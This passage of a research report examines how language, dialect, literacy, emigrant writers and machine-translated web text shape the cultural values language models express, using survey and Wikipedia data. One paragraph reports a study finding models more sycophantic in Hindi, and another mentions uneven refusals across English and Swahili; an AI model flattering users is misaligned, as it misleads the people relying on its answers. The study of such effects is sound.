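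*Measuring the Machine* reports that model answers are sensitive to the spelling of "organisation". This looks like noise, but it could also be a response to a hint that the user is British. Testing a deliberate misspelling would help distinguish these explanations. If "organizaton" changes the answers as much as "organisation" does, the model is probably just sensitive to small changes in spelling. If only the British spelling changes them, and they move toward British survey answers, the country is a better explanation. Even then, the spelling isn't specific to Britain, since people in India, Nigeria and Australia also use it.

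Script can be a more specific cue than language. The latest World Values Survey wave has separate samples for mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, so researchers can check whether switching to traditional characters moves a model's answers toward the Taiwanese or Hong Kong averages. They should convert the characters first and change the vocabulary separately. Converting the characters still changes how the model splits the text into tokens, and *Characterizing Bias* found that this alone can affect its choices.

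Models sometimes don't respond to cues. *ALBA* (2026), a set of tests for European Portuguese, notes that it is hard to get a reply without Brazilian influence, even with a prompt in European Portuguese. Researchers can check whether a reply uses the prompt's variety, but a reply in the wrong variety doesn't prove that the cue had no effect. Sallouh and colleagues identified Arabic dialects from models' internal numbers better than chance, even though models tend to reply in the standard variety.

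A further problem is that dialect also suggests class, education and informality. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Hassan and colleagues in which models rated sentences in African American English more negatively than equivalent sentences in Standard American English. Both varieties are American, so a difference in country can't explain the result.

Switching from Modern Standard Arabic to Egyptian Arabic also makes the prompt both more Egyptian and more casual, so if the advice becomes warmer, either change could be responsible. Comparing Egyptian with Moroccan Arabic in equally casual messages would come closer to isolating the effect of country. European and Brazilian Portuguese are easier to compare because both have a formal standard, so a researcher can write the same polite letter in each.

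## What does text in a former colonial language say about the people who use it?

English text written by Nigerians doesn't represent the values of Nigerians in general. Few Nigerians speak English at home, many can't read it, and those who publish in it have usually had more schooling than other Nigerians. If a developer could sort all English text by country, that would avoid blending several countries, but the Nigerian text would still be unrepresentative. French in Senegal and Portuguese in Mozambique raise the same problem.

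Afrobarometer (2025) released raw counts from its 2022 surveys, which record the language people speak at home and the language of the interview. The table adds rough estimates of how many people can use the official language at all.

| Country | Official language | Can use it | Speak it at home | Interviews held in it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nigeria | English | about half | 7.5% | 44.9% |
| Senegal | French | about a quarter | 2.4% | 28.5% |
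| Mozambique | Portuguese | about half | 36.3% | 88.6% |

The "can use it" estimates come from different measures. For Nigeria, the newspaper BusinessDay reports from an official 2018–19 survey that 58.5% of males and 49.0% of females over five could read and write English. CLEAR Global's *Language data for Mozambique* says around half of Mozambicans speak Portuguese.

CERMF's *La population du monde francophone dépasse les 600 millions* (2026) takes the Senegalese figure from the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), an association of mostly French-speaking states. The figure is consistent with OIF's *La Langue française dans le monde* (2026), which projects that the share of French speakers in Senegal will rise by 75% but still be below 50% in 2070. The current share must then be below 50/1.75, or about 29%.

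The OIF's *La Langue française dans le monde, Synthèse 2026* (2026) estimates the number of French speakers in many African countries by multiplying the population by the rate of literacy in French. This leaves out a market trader who speaks French but can't read it. The omission would be a flaw for most purposes, but it is useful here because she couldn't have written any of the French text in a model's training data.

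### Who gets to write

Literacy depends heavily on money and place. In Nigerian cities, 76.2% of males and 65.5% of females could read and write English, well above the national rates. Among Nigerians aged 15 to 24, 97% of the wealthiest were literate, compared with 32% of the poorest, according to 2021 UNICEF data cited by the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA. The UNICEF figures cover literacy in any language, so the gap isn't specific to English, but someone who can't read at all can't write in English either.

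Suppose 30% of a country's people are educated city dwellers who rate the importance of obedience at 5 out of 10, and the other 70% rate it at 8. The population average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1. If the city dwellers write 90% of the English text, the average in the text is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3. A model that learned this text perfectly would be 1.8 points below the country's average, even though every writer is a citizen living in the country.

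In general:

text average − population average = covariance(amount written, answer) / average amount written

The covariance measures whether people who write more also tend to give higher or lower answers. If it is zero, it doesn't matter that only a few people write. So if rich and poor people disagree about obedience but agree about the importance of family, selection could badly distort a model's answers about obedience while barely changing its answers about family.

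Collecting more text doesn't help, because the amount of text isn't in the formula. Giving more weight to poor and rural writers would help only if they resembled the poor and rural people who don't write, but they differ at least in their schooling.

Surveys can have the same problem. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, a 2026 survey in 13 countries, used translated questionnaires in nine of them but only English in India and Nigeria. The researchers weighted the answers to reflect each country's population, but weighting can't recover the opinions of people who couldn't take part because the questionnaire was in English.

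It is harder to show that selection explains what models do. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models match higher-class and better-educated respondents more closely, as selection would predict. But their averages include Americans as well as Egyptians, so the pattern may have little to do with Egypt.

### Which Nigerians answer in English?

The use of English also varies by region. Of the 1,600 Nigerians in the 2022 survey, 186 spoke Igbo at home, but Afrobarometer held only 40 interviews in Igbo. At least 146 Igbo speakers, or 78%, therefore answered in another language. By the same calculation, at least 72% of Yoruba speakers did too. By contrast, 524 people spoke Hausa at home and 559 were interviewed in it.

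Igbo and Yoruba are languages of the south, while Hausa is the main language of the largely Muslim north. A researcher who compares Nigerians' answers in English with those in Hausa is therefore also comparing south with north and, to a large extent, Christians with Muslims. The same is probably true of comparing English text with Hausa text, although we can't infer this from interview counts.

The language of an interview is an unreliable guide to which languages people use. Afrobarometer lets respondents choose the interview language, according to its *Summary of results for Nigeria, 2020* (2021). But in a World Bank phone survey in Nigeria, only 26.1% of interviews were in English, and far more were in Yoruba and Igbo.

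Afrobarometer held 88.6% of its interviews in Mozambique in Portuguese, though only about half the population speaks it. The interviewer's home language was Portuguese in 92.6% of the interviews, according to data in the IHSN (2025) survey catalogue. Respondents may have chosen Portuguese because the interviewer seemed to prefer it, or the sample may have contained too many Portuguese speakers. The share of respondents who spoke Portuguese at home fell from 46.1% in Afrobarometer (2023) data from the previous round to 36.3% in this one, more likely because of sampling than because families changed language. In either case, a model that matches the Mozambican average may partly be matching the Mozambicans most at ease in Portuguese.

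### One person, two languages

A Senegalese judge might write her rulings in French and congratulate her cousin on his wedding in Wolof. A model trained on both would learn rules and impersonal argument from the French text, and kinship and blessings from the Wolof. If it then gave stricter advice in French, a researcher might conclude that French brings out French values, even though the same Senegalese woman wrote the text in both languages.

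Using different languages for different purposes in this way is common in former colonies. *Where Are We?* (2025), a study of language models and African languages, notes that Africa's major newspapers and government publications appear mostly in English, French and Portuguese. Nigeria has 512 indigenous languages and recognises three of them, only at the regional level. The African Union publishes its website and documents in English and French, although Swahili is one of its official languages.

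The OIF describes French as the language of the state and school in Réunion, a French department, and Creole as the language of intimacy, the street and feeling. In the Comoros, French is used for administration and schooling, while Arabic is tied to religious identity. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) traces the split between languages among Igbo speakers to colonial schools, which taught concepts in one language while children lived their daily lives in another.

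Many people also mix their languages. The OIF reports that people in Dakar combine French with national languages and English, and that institutions often regard this as bad French. A corpus sorted by language has no obvious place for mixed text, though it may be closer to how people talk about their own lives than a French newspaper or a Wolof sermon is.

Comparing texts of the same kind would help to separate the effect of a text's purpose from differences between writers. If the gap between French and Wolof disappears when both samples consist of family advice, the difference in purpose probably caused it. If the gap remains, the writers may differ. Researchers can also use Afrobarometer's data for a rough comparison of Igbo speakers who chose to answer in English with those who chose Igbo. Any difference could arise because people with different values choose English or because the same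 people answer differently in English. Researchers could settle this only by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to a language.

### Few tests of models

Very few studies have asked a model the same value questions about an African or South Asian country in both the colonial language and a local one, and compared its answers with those of people there. Most of the evidence is about India.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared models with people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using prompts in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. It placed responses on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as physical and economic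 security, to self-expression values.

The models' responses were mostly secular-rational and self-expressive in every language except Hindi, in which some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. This shift may not reflect culture, because only some models showed it, and their Hindi training text differs from their English training text in who wrote it, what it covers and how much of it there is.

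*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) set out to ask models questions about Indian and American values in four ways: in English with no country named, in English with the model asked to answer as an average person in a named country, in Hindi with English instructions, and entirely in Hindi. The researchers dropped the all-Hindi version because the models followed Hindi instructions so poorly. The remaining Hindi version mixes the two languages in a way few Indian users would type. Even models tuned on Indian languages were not aligned with Indian values.

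Researchers could also mistake greater sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for a cultural difference. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) tested four small models and found all of them more sycophantic in Hindi, by 12 to 16 percentage points. With 50 prompts per model, 12 points is only about six prompts, and for one model the gap was not statistically significant. The study also separated the effect of Hindi from that of adapting the prompts to Indian culture, and attributed the gap mainly to the adaptation. Researchers who translate a questionnaire and swap in local names and customs at the same time may therefore attribute an effect of the new content to the language.

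For sub-Saharan Africa, no study seems to have given a model a value survey about one country in both a former colonial language and a local one. The closest studies test facts or stereotypes instead of values. *NaijaFacts* (2026) separates the effect of language from that of knowledge, using facts about Nigeria. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stereotypes in English and Swahili. In that study, models refused 169 times in one language and never in the other. Native speakers also found errors in the machine-translated Swahili, such as the use of a word for consolation in the phrase "comfort zone".

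In North Africa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested how well language models match Egyptians in Arabic and in English, the former colonial power's language. LLaMA-2-Chat matched Egyptians worse in Arabic than in English. AceGPT-Chat, a version of the same model with further training on Arabic and English, matched them better in Arabic (49.49 against 46.15). Using the local language therefore doesn't always improve the match, and in this test it did so only after developers had trained the model further in Arabic.

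### Does Hausa give the authentic local view?

If English reflects a schooled minority, prompting in Hausa or Wolof is unlikely to solve the problem, because models have had little chance to learn from a broad range of Hausa and Wolof speakers.

Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, found that sub-Saharan Africa had 10.1% of the world's people but 2.6% of the words in a large web collection from 2014 to 2017. Most of the collection was in a few big languages, and only 205 languages had at least 100,000 words, about the length of one novel. They concluded that people in many countries default online to global languages that they don't speak natively.

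Models handle such languages badly as a result. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which covers 14 African languages, Wolof had some of the weakest results. A low score could mean that GPT-4o had refused to answer or had switched to English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Kenya's AI safety institute reports that models sometimes mixed English into their Swahili answers or misread the question.

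In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model was asked in Hausa what *dahu* is (a food made from millet) and answered entirely in Chinese. Versions with extra training on example answers replied in fluent Hausa, but wrongly, and the evaluation still rated those replies as high in quality and helpful. If a model can give a wrong answer about a millet dish in fluent Hausa, its fluent Hausa answers about marriage are not much evidence of what Hausa speakers think.

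Prompting a model in a local language doesn't reliably improve its answers about local customs. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) asked models about Indian subcultures, such as the Kota people of the Nilgiri hills, and had native speakers translate the prompts into regional languages. In most cases, the models did worse with the translated prompts than with the English ones.

Hausa and Wolof text also comes from a selected group of writers. Someone who writes Wolof for the web can read, owns a device and has chosen Wolof over French, perhaps for religious or political reasons. Some of the text is religious or machine-translated. When text is scarce, a few people can have a lot of influence. *NaijaFacts* lists a Nigerian model tuned on roughly 200,000 instruction samples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Whoever wrote the Hausa samples may have shaped the values it expresses in Hausa more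 than millions of Hausa speakers did.

Careful fieldwork has also had to rely on English. For *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of African stereotypes, interviewers spoke to people in their preferred languages but recorded the answers in English, and linguists then translated them back into those languages.

### English as a Nigerian language

Even so, English is not foreign to Nigeria. Nigerians with different first languages use it to argue about bride price, church and politics, and Chinua Achebe wrote *Things Fall Apart*, a novel about an Igbo village, in English. French has also taken local forms in Africa. In Abidjan, people speak Nouchi, a mixture of French and local languages, and the OIF credits Senegalese rappers such as Didier Awadi with popularising a politically engaged African French. Indian English can equally be considered an Indian language.

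A Nigerian who defends arranged marriage in English is expressing a Nigerian opinion. This is a strong reason not to assume that text in a former colonial language expresses colonial values. It does less to address the selection problem, because however local the English is, the text still leaves out Nigerians who can't write it.

English text may represent more of Nigeria's language groups than Hausa text does, though mostly through people with schooling. Hausa is the home language of about a third of the survey's respondents. Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language, might include more people of lower social status than English does. It was the language of 12.7% of the 2022 interviews, though only 2.4% of respondents spoke it at home.

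A model won't draw much on Nigerian English unless something in the prompt points to Nigeria, since Nigerians wrote only a small part of its English text. But naming the country may lead the model to draw on what foreigners write about Nigerians instead. A prompt in Nigerian English or Pidgin points to Nigeria without naming it. Researchers could then compare the model's answers with those of Nigerians interviewed in the same language, rather than with a national average that fits neither English nor Hausa speakers.

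## Do the writers live in the country the language suggests?

A person who writes in Persian may live in Tehran, but may also live in Toronto or Los Angeles. Emigrants can be a small part of a language's speakers and still write much of its text. If a tenth of the speakers live abroad, and each publishes ten times as much online as a speaker at home, the emigrants write more than half:

emigrants' share of text = (0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%

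A model trained on this text could pick up emigrants' values, while researchers compare its answers with a national survey that leaves emigrants out.

### Why emigrants may write more

On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, the Iranian authorities shut down almost all of the country's internet. The Reuters Institute's *How to cover a country cut out from the Internet?* (2026) describes it as Iran's longest shutdown, following shutdowns of a week in November 2019 and nearly two weeks in 2025. Reporters in Iran also risk arrest, interrogation and professional bans. Exiled journalists face hacking attempts and threats against their relatives, but they can publish.

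Poverty can have a similar effect, because people who can't afford an internet connection don't write online, but their relatives abroad can. Access matters to how much text a country produces. Dunn and Adams found a correlation of 0.39 between a country's population and the number of words on its websites, which rose to 0.49 when they adjusted the population for internet access.

But a large diaspora in a rich, free country doesn't always write much in its old language. The United States has the fifth-largest population of native Spanish speakers, but it supplied only about 2% of the most active editors of Spanish Wikipedia in September 2019, according to figures in *How many people edit in your favorite language?* (Smallbones, 2019). Spain supplied 36% and Argentina 17%. Most Spanish speakers live in countries where they can edit freely, and many in the United States may prefer to write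 in English. The figures leave out Cuba and Venezuela, whose emigrants might make up a larger share of their writers.

### Persian outlets abroad

Exiled Persian-language outlets write largely for people in Iran. Zamaneh Media, based in Amsterdam, told the Reuters Institute that 70% of its audience is inside the country. Many of these readers get around the government's block by using copies of the site at other addresses or a VPN, which routes their connection through another server, often abroad.

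The audience for such outlets is large. In a 2023 survey by GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, 54% of respondents said they followed the exile channel Iran International often or sometimes, compared with 37% for BBC Persian and 36% for Iran's state broadcaster. Iran International reported these results and had helped GAMAAN distribute an earlier survey, so its lead may be exaggerated. Audience figures also don't show how much text an outlet publishes.

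Exile sites can also publish work by people who still live in the country. IranWire combines professional journalists in the diaspora with citizen journalists in Iran, according to RSF's *Media blackout in Iran*. Golpy (2024) describes similar cooperation between local journalists, digital platforms and the diaspora to get round censorship. An article might therefore quote a witness in Shiraz and be edited in London. During the 2026 shutdown, the exiled journalist Omid Rezaee lost contact with his sources and said that exile journalism shuts down too when that happens.

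### Where Persian Wikipedia's editors live

Wikipedia records when each edit was made, so it is possible to estimate how many writers live abroad. Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész (2011) used these times in *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity* to work out where the editors of large editions live. In most editions, activity is lowest at about six in the morning. If the editors are spread over several time zones, some are awake while others sleep, so activity drops less at night.

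They averaged the ten editions with the deepest drops to get a standard daily curve, then looked for the mixture of time zones that best reproduced each of the other editions they examined:

activity at time t = sum over zones of (zone's share × standard curve shifted to that zone)

Only an estimated 45% of edits in Persian came from Iran, although over 70% of the language's native speakers live there. Yasseri and colleagues suggest internet restrictions and the emigration of students and scholars as causes.

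That estimate of Iran's share may be too low. The method assumes that people everywhere follow the same daily rhythm, and the editions with the deepest drops include Italian, Hungarian and Dutch. If Iranians edit later at night than Italians do, the method will wrongly count some of them as people in the Americas. Yasseri and colleagues found that Japanese, Chinese and Korean editors were unusually active in the evening and at night, which they linked partly to long working hours.

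Martin (2006), in *Edits by project and country of origin*, got a very different result by tracing the internet addresses from which people edited: 76.2% of Persian edits came from Iran. If anything, this method should undercount Iran, because an Iranian who connects through a foreign server seems to be abroad, while few emigrants have a reason to connect through Iran. The emigrants' share would have to have grown very fast between the two studies to explain the whole difference, because Yasseri and colleagues used all edits up to their own study, including the earlier ones.

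Persian is also a native language in countries neighbouring Iran, so some people who write in Persian outside Iran are not emigrants. The method can't reliably distinguish these countries from Iran because their time zones are too close.

### Chinese Wikipedia

Chinese Wikipedia's editors include emigrants, but also people who have never lived in mainland China. From April 2010 to March 2011, 37.8% of edits came from Taiwan, 26.2% from Hong Kong and 17.7% from the mainland. Another 8.4% came from the United States and Canada, nearly half the mainland's share, though the two countries have far fewer Chinese speakers.

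China blocked the Chinese edition of Wikipedia in 2015 and all editions in 2019. A mainland contributor writing in The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's community newspaper, estimated that the Chinese edition's contributors were split about equally among Hong Kong, Taiwan and the mainland. Beijing had only one or two dozen active contributors, and the articles on many large mainland cities were less detailed than those on a single town in Taiwan.

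These figures are hard to reconcile with a report by Fast Company Middle East that mainland editors were the majority in 2014. VPNs may explain some of the disagreement. Hundreds of mainland volunteers use them to reach the site, and a count based on internet addresses may place these people in the country where their VPN server is.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes monthly figures on editors by country, but they are too incomplete and imprecise to show whether an edition's writers live in the country its language suggests. For September 2019, Smallbones found at least 51 people in the United States who had each made 100 or more edits to the Chinese edition that month, and at least 11 who had made that many to the Persian edition. To protect editors, the foundation leaves out about 30 countries, including China, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share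 of all the Chinese edition's editors the 51 represent. It also gives ranges instead of exact counts and, according to its *Data Platform/Data Lake/Edits/Geoeditors/Public*, counts a person twice if they edit both with and without an account.

Wikipedia is an unusual sample of Chinese text. Pew Research Center notes that Baidu Baike, a similar site, is available on the mainland. A model trained on both would learn from a different mix of writers than one trained on Wikipedia alone.

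### Do emigrants have different values?

Text written by emigrants distorts a model's picture of a country's values only if emigrants and the people who stayed disagree. In a GAMAAN survey in December 2022, Maleki and Tamimi Arab asked Iranians at home and abroad many of the same questions (*Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2022 Nationwide Protests*, 2023). Over 158,000 people in Iran and 42,000 abroad completed it.

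| Answer | In Iran | Abroad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would vote against the Islamic Republic | 81% | 99% |
| Prefers a parliamentary republic | 12% | 29% |
| Prefers a constitutional monarchy | 22% | 25% |
| Opposes the death penalty for officials responsible for killings | 24% | 48% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Emigrants were about twice as likely to oppose the death penalty, but hardly more likely to want a monarchy. Most of the questions are about politics, so the survey provides little evidence about differences over, say, family or religion.

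The numbers for emigrants are also less reliable. Maleki and Tamimi Arab weighted the answers from Iran to match its literate adults, but not those from abroad, and they say the results don't represent the whole diaspora. Iran International and Voice of America's Persian service helped distribute the survey, and emigrants who follow such channels may oppose the government more than other emigrants do.

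#### Who leaves

People who emigrate may already have held different views from those who stayed. In Iran, age made the largest difference among the characteristics reported, with 90% of people aged 19 to 29 opposing the Islamic Republic. Opposition among university graduates differed from that among other people by only about one point. Even a diaspora made up entirely of people in their twenties would therefore probably not reach 99%, though a group that was also mostly urban and female might come closer. The rest of the gap could arise because the government's opponents are more likely to leave than other people of the same age and education.

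Money as well as politics affects who leaves a country. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) found that about 43% of people in Iran wanted to leave if conditions stayed as they were. About 32% wanted to migrate legally but lacked the means, only 6% were planning to do so or taking steps toward it, and another 5% were considering asylum.

These answers could help separate the effect of who leaves from the effect of what people learn abroad. If the 6% already oppose the death penalty far more than other Iranians, life abroad can't be the reason. Maleki's survey also asked about political orientation, so researchers could at least make this comparison for politics. The weighted sample is equivalent to about 6,200 people, so the 6% are about 370, enough to detect a large difference. However, some of them will never leave. The survey was also online and reached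 people through VPN services, so it may have missed Iranians who use neither the internet nor a VPN.

#### What they learn abroad, and when they left

An Iranian who moves to a country without the death penalty may come to oppose it, or she may have opposed it already and now feel freer to say so. In the 2026 survey, a quarter of respondents in Iran would not say whether they had joined that January's protests, and Maleki attributes this partly to fear. Interviewing the same people before and after they emigrate would show whether their answers change. The interviews would need to include questions on which people had no reason to hide their views to show that their values had changed too.

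Opinion in the home country also changes after people leave. In GAMAAN's surveys, 71% of Iranians opposed the Islamic Republic in March 2019 and 81% did in December 2022. If emigrants had kept the average views of the time they left, those who left in 2019 would have opposed it less than people at home did in 2022. Departure dates alone therefore can't explain why emigrants opposed it more. They could explain a lot on other questions, such as marriage, where a family that left decades ago may keep attitudes that people at home have since given up.

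Emigrant text may reflect the views of people at home better than text published there. In 2022, four in five Iranians opposed the Islamic Republic, but a newspaper in Tehran could not safely have called for its abolition. Exile outlets would have been closer to public opinion on that question, though they might have been further from it on the death penalty.

### Web domains miss most sites

Researchers usually infer where a text was written from the website's national domain, as Dunn and Adams did for web pages from 2014 to 2017. Dunn and Adams assumed only that someone in the country had produced the text, not that the writer was born there. They had to drop .com addresses, which don't indicate a country, and national endings that companies use for other purposes, such as .ai and .tv.

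This makes most diaspora sites invisible. An outlet that the Iranian government blocks has good reasons to avoid .ir, and a .com address suits readers in many countries. Suppose a corpus has 100 million words of Persian, distributed like this:

| Writers | Country domain | .com |
|---|---:|---:|
| In Iran | 40 million | 20 million |
| Abroad | 5 million | 35 million |

People abroad wrote 40 million of the 100 million words in the Persian corpus. If a researcher drops the .com pages, 45 million words remain, and only 5 million of those, or 11%, come from abroad. She would conclude that nearly all Persian text comes from Iran. But a developer who trains a model on the whole corpus would still use the 35 million words from abroad that she dropped.

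Self-descriptions locate far more sites than country domains do. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page about their creator. The sites come from 2020 to 2023 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train language models. A program picked out place names on the pages about creators and matched them to countries. It found at least one country for 63.2% of the sites, whereas country domains would have located only 10.38%.

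Lucy and colleagues labelled each site with the country its page mentioned most. They report 91.0% accuracy for the labels overall. In 200 pages they checked by hand, 79.46% of the sites with a detected country came from or were located in the country mentioned most often.

Emigrants no longer live in the country they come from. A dentist's website might say that she was born in Isfahan, studied in Tehran and now practises in Toronto. The program would label the site Iranian because it mentions two places in Iran and one in Canada. A check that accepts either origin or location might not count this as an error.

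Many sites have no self-description, and exiled writers who fear for their relatives may not say where they live. *AboutMe* also covers only English, so researchers would need to adapt its method for Persian or Chinese.

Developers' filters also change the mix of countries. In *AboutMe*, one widely used set of quality rules removed 31% of pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 26% of pages from sites in Northern Europe.

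### Internet addresses and user profiles

Researchers can trace a website's internet address to the country where its server is, but the writer may live elsewhere. A blogger in Tehran may rent space on a server in Germany. The address a Wikimedia editor connects from is better evidence. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects* (2020) describes it as a highly accurate guide to the editor's country. That is probably true where people connect directly, but censorship encourages them to use VPNs, which can hide their country. The method therefore works worst in the countries where emigrants are likely to write the largest share of the text.

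Researchers can estimate where social media users live from the location attached to a post or the one listed in the user's profile. A post's location shows where someone was when they wrote it, which could be somewhere they were on holiday. Users type in their own profile location, and an emigrant in Berlin may still put Tehran.

Dunn and Adams collected web pages, and tweets from 2017 to early 2019. The number of words from each country in the web pages was almost unrelated to the number in the tweets, with a correlation of 0.05. Mandarin made up 5.0% of the web text but 0.1% of the tweets, probably in large part because China blocks Twitter. The number of words per country followed population more closely in the tweets than in the web pages, with a correlation of 0.60 for the tweets after adjusting for national income. Both collections are now old, and Twitter in particular has changed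 a great deal since.

None of these methods reliably distinguishes an emigrant from a foreigner who has learned the language, and none routinely shows when an emigrant left.

### How much could diaspora text change a model's answers?

No published study appears to have measured how diaspora text affects the values a model expresses. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points to a wider lack of research and calls for causal studies that connect training choices to how appropriately models behave in different cultures.

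The Iranian figures allow a rough calculation of what the effect might be. If everyone wrote what they thought, and a model reproduced the mixture exactly, its answers would differ from opinion at home by:

shift = emigrants' share of text × (emigrants' average − average at home)

Support for a parliamentary republic was 17 points higher abroad than in Iran. If 24% of the text came from outside Iran, as in Martin's count of Wikipedia edits, support among its writers would be about 4 points higher than in Iran. If 55% did, as Yasseri and colleagues' estimate implies, it would be about 9 points higher. For a constitutional monarchy, even the 55% share would add less than 2 points, which would be very hard to detect in a model. Emigrants could write a much larger share of political text than of an encyclopedia, because political text is more dangerous to publish in Iran.

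To measure the effect, researchers would need Persian texts of the same kind and on the same subjects, with a record of each writer's country of origin, country of residence and year of departure. They would also need to ask emigrants and people who stayed in their home country the same questions about values, in Persian, and weight both samples properly. Finally, they would need to know how much text by emigrants a real training corpus contains after filtering, including text from .com sites.

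## How much text in a language was translated or written by non-speakers?

Some of the Swahili text on the web comes from people who don't speak Swahili. For example, an American might write an article about being taken more seriously at work, and a website might machine-translate it into Swahili and 30 other languages. The Swahili version keeps the American topic, examples and picture of a good employee, so a model trained on it learns to give American career advice in Swahili.

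No Swahili speaker wrote the page, so finding out where Swahili speakers live doesn't help here. The problem also differs from a mistranslated survey question, which distorts a measurement of the model but doesn't change the model itself.

### Finding translated sentences

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, searched for sentences that appear on the web in more than one language. They started with sentence pairs from Common Crawl pages of December 2017 to February 2020. A program had turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning got similar numbers in any language, and had paired the closest ones. Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into groups. For example, if "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" and with Portuguese "olá", all three form one group. The groups contain 6.4 billion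 sentences in 90 languages.

| Languages in the group | Share of all grouped sentences | Estimated translation quality | Conversation and opinion (English sentences) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

The last three rows add up to 57.1% of the sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web. In the crawl, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences had at least one translation. These figures include originals as well as translations.

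In the ten languages with the least text, a sentence belonged to a group of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Translation quality falls as groups grow, which suggests that machines produced most of the translations in large groups. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages. They couldn't calculate that fraction for the 36 smallest, because nobody had published their total number of sentences.

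Their method probably finds machine translations more easily than human ones. The program that matches sentences rates machine translations as closer to the original, and Common Crawl follows links, which often lead from a page to its translated versions. But the program misses more pairs in small languages, and the crawl ended in early 2020, before chatbots made translation even easier.

### Mostly advice

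The last column of the table matters most for values. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. News, law and business were less common in the second group.

Thompson and colleagues then looked up 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences. Most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, on subjects such as being careful about your choices or deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so the articles were probably written in English first, most likely for advertising revenue.

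A translated article about deciding to be happy could affect a model's values much more than a translated page of opening hours, because the article treats happiness as a personal choice and expects readers to put themselves first sometimes. If such articles make up much of the text in a small language, a model could learn a lot of the advice it gives in that language from them.

### A newer count, for Yiddish

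Katz, Goldman and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used multilingual web corpus, in *MameLoshnLM* (2026). They looked for web addresses in which Yiddish was one of many automatically generated versions of the same site, ran a second program to identify the language, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand. They found that 42.2% of the pages were genuine Yiddish from known sources, at least 29.8% were machine-translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script. The remaining 6.2% included fragments and small, uncatalogued sources.

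Machine translation accounts for at least 38% of what remains after excluding the Hebrew pages. This is better evidence than the estimates for small languages in general, because people who know the language checked the sites. But it covers only one language, and mC4 is several years old.

Removing the translations still doesn't produce a sample of today's Yiddish speakers. Katz and colleagues built a cleaner corpus of 915 million words, 79% of which come from digitised books, mostly from the past 100 years. A model trained on it would learn from real Yiddish writers, but many of them died long ago.

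### Bibles

Some translations are by people rather than machines. The complete Bible exists in more than 700 languages, about twice as many as have a Wikipedia, and churches have put many of these translations online.

Scripture can make up most of the text in a small language. The Yiddish translation of the Hebrew Bible in the corpus that Katz and colleagues built has about 550,000 words, only 0.06% of the corpus. But Dunn and Adams found that few languages have much text on the web. In a language with 100,000 words of other text, a Bible translation of that length would make up 85% of that language's text.

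The values in translated text may still be close to those of the speakers. In a devout Christian community, people read the Bible, quote it and try to live by it. A model that rates God's importance at 10 out of 10 could match a local survey perfectly, even though it learned the answer from a text the community did not write. But the Bible is also available in Hausa, and most Hausa speakers are Muslim. Training models on parallel Bible and Quran text would show more directly how much scripture affects their answers.

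### Encyclopedias by outsiders

Developers like Wikipedia because it is clean, free and available in over 340 languages, but some editions have had hardly any editors who speak the language.

An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote nearly 23,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) dates the first to around 2008. According to Verdict, the teenager acted in good faith and translated individual words, not always correctly, but kept English grammar and sentence structure. After a Reddit post drew attention to the articles in August 2020, Wikipedia's editors deleted most of them.

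The Greenlandic Wikipedia fared worse. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed in two decades, according to a statement in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* accepting a proposal to close the edition. Much of the text came from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, and was often nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* says Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. It also warns that bad translations could enter the training data of later translation programs, which would then produce more of them.

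These may not be isolated cases. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40–60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the Inuktitut edition and found that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. That figure includes pages with only one translated paragraph.

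An encyclopedia written badly by non-speakers probably affects the values a model expresses less than translated advice does, since an article about a Scottish river contains few opinions, whoever wrote it. Such an encyclopedia is likely to do more damage to the model's grasp of the language, and a poor grasp can distort the model's answers to value questions in other ways.

### Translating text to train models

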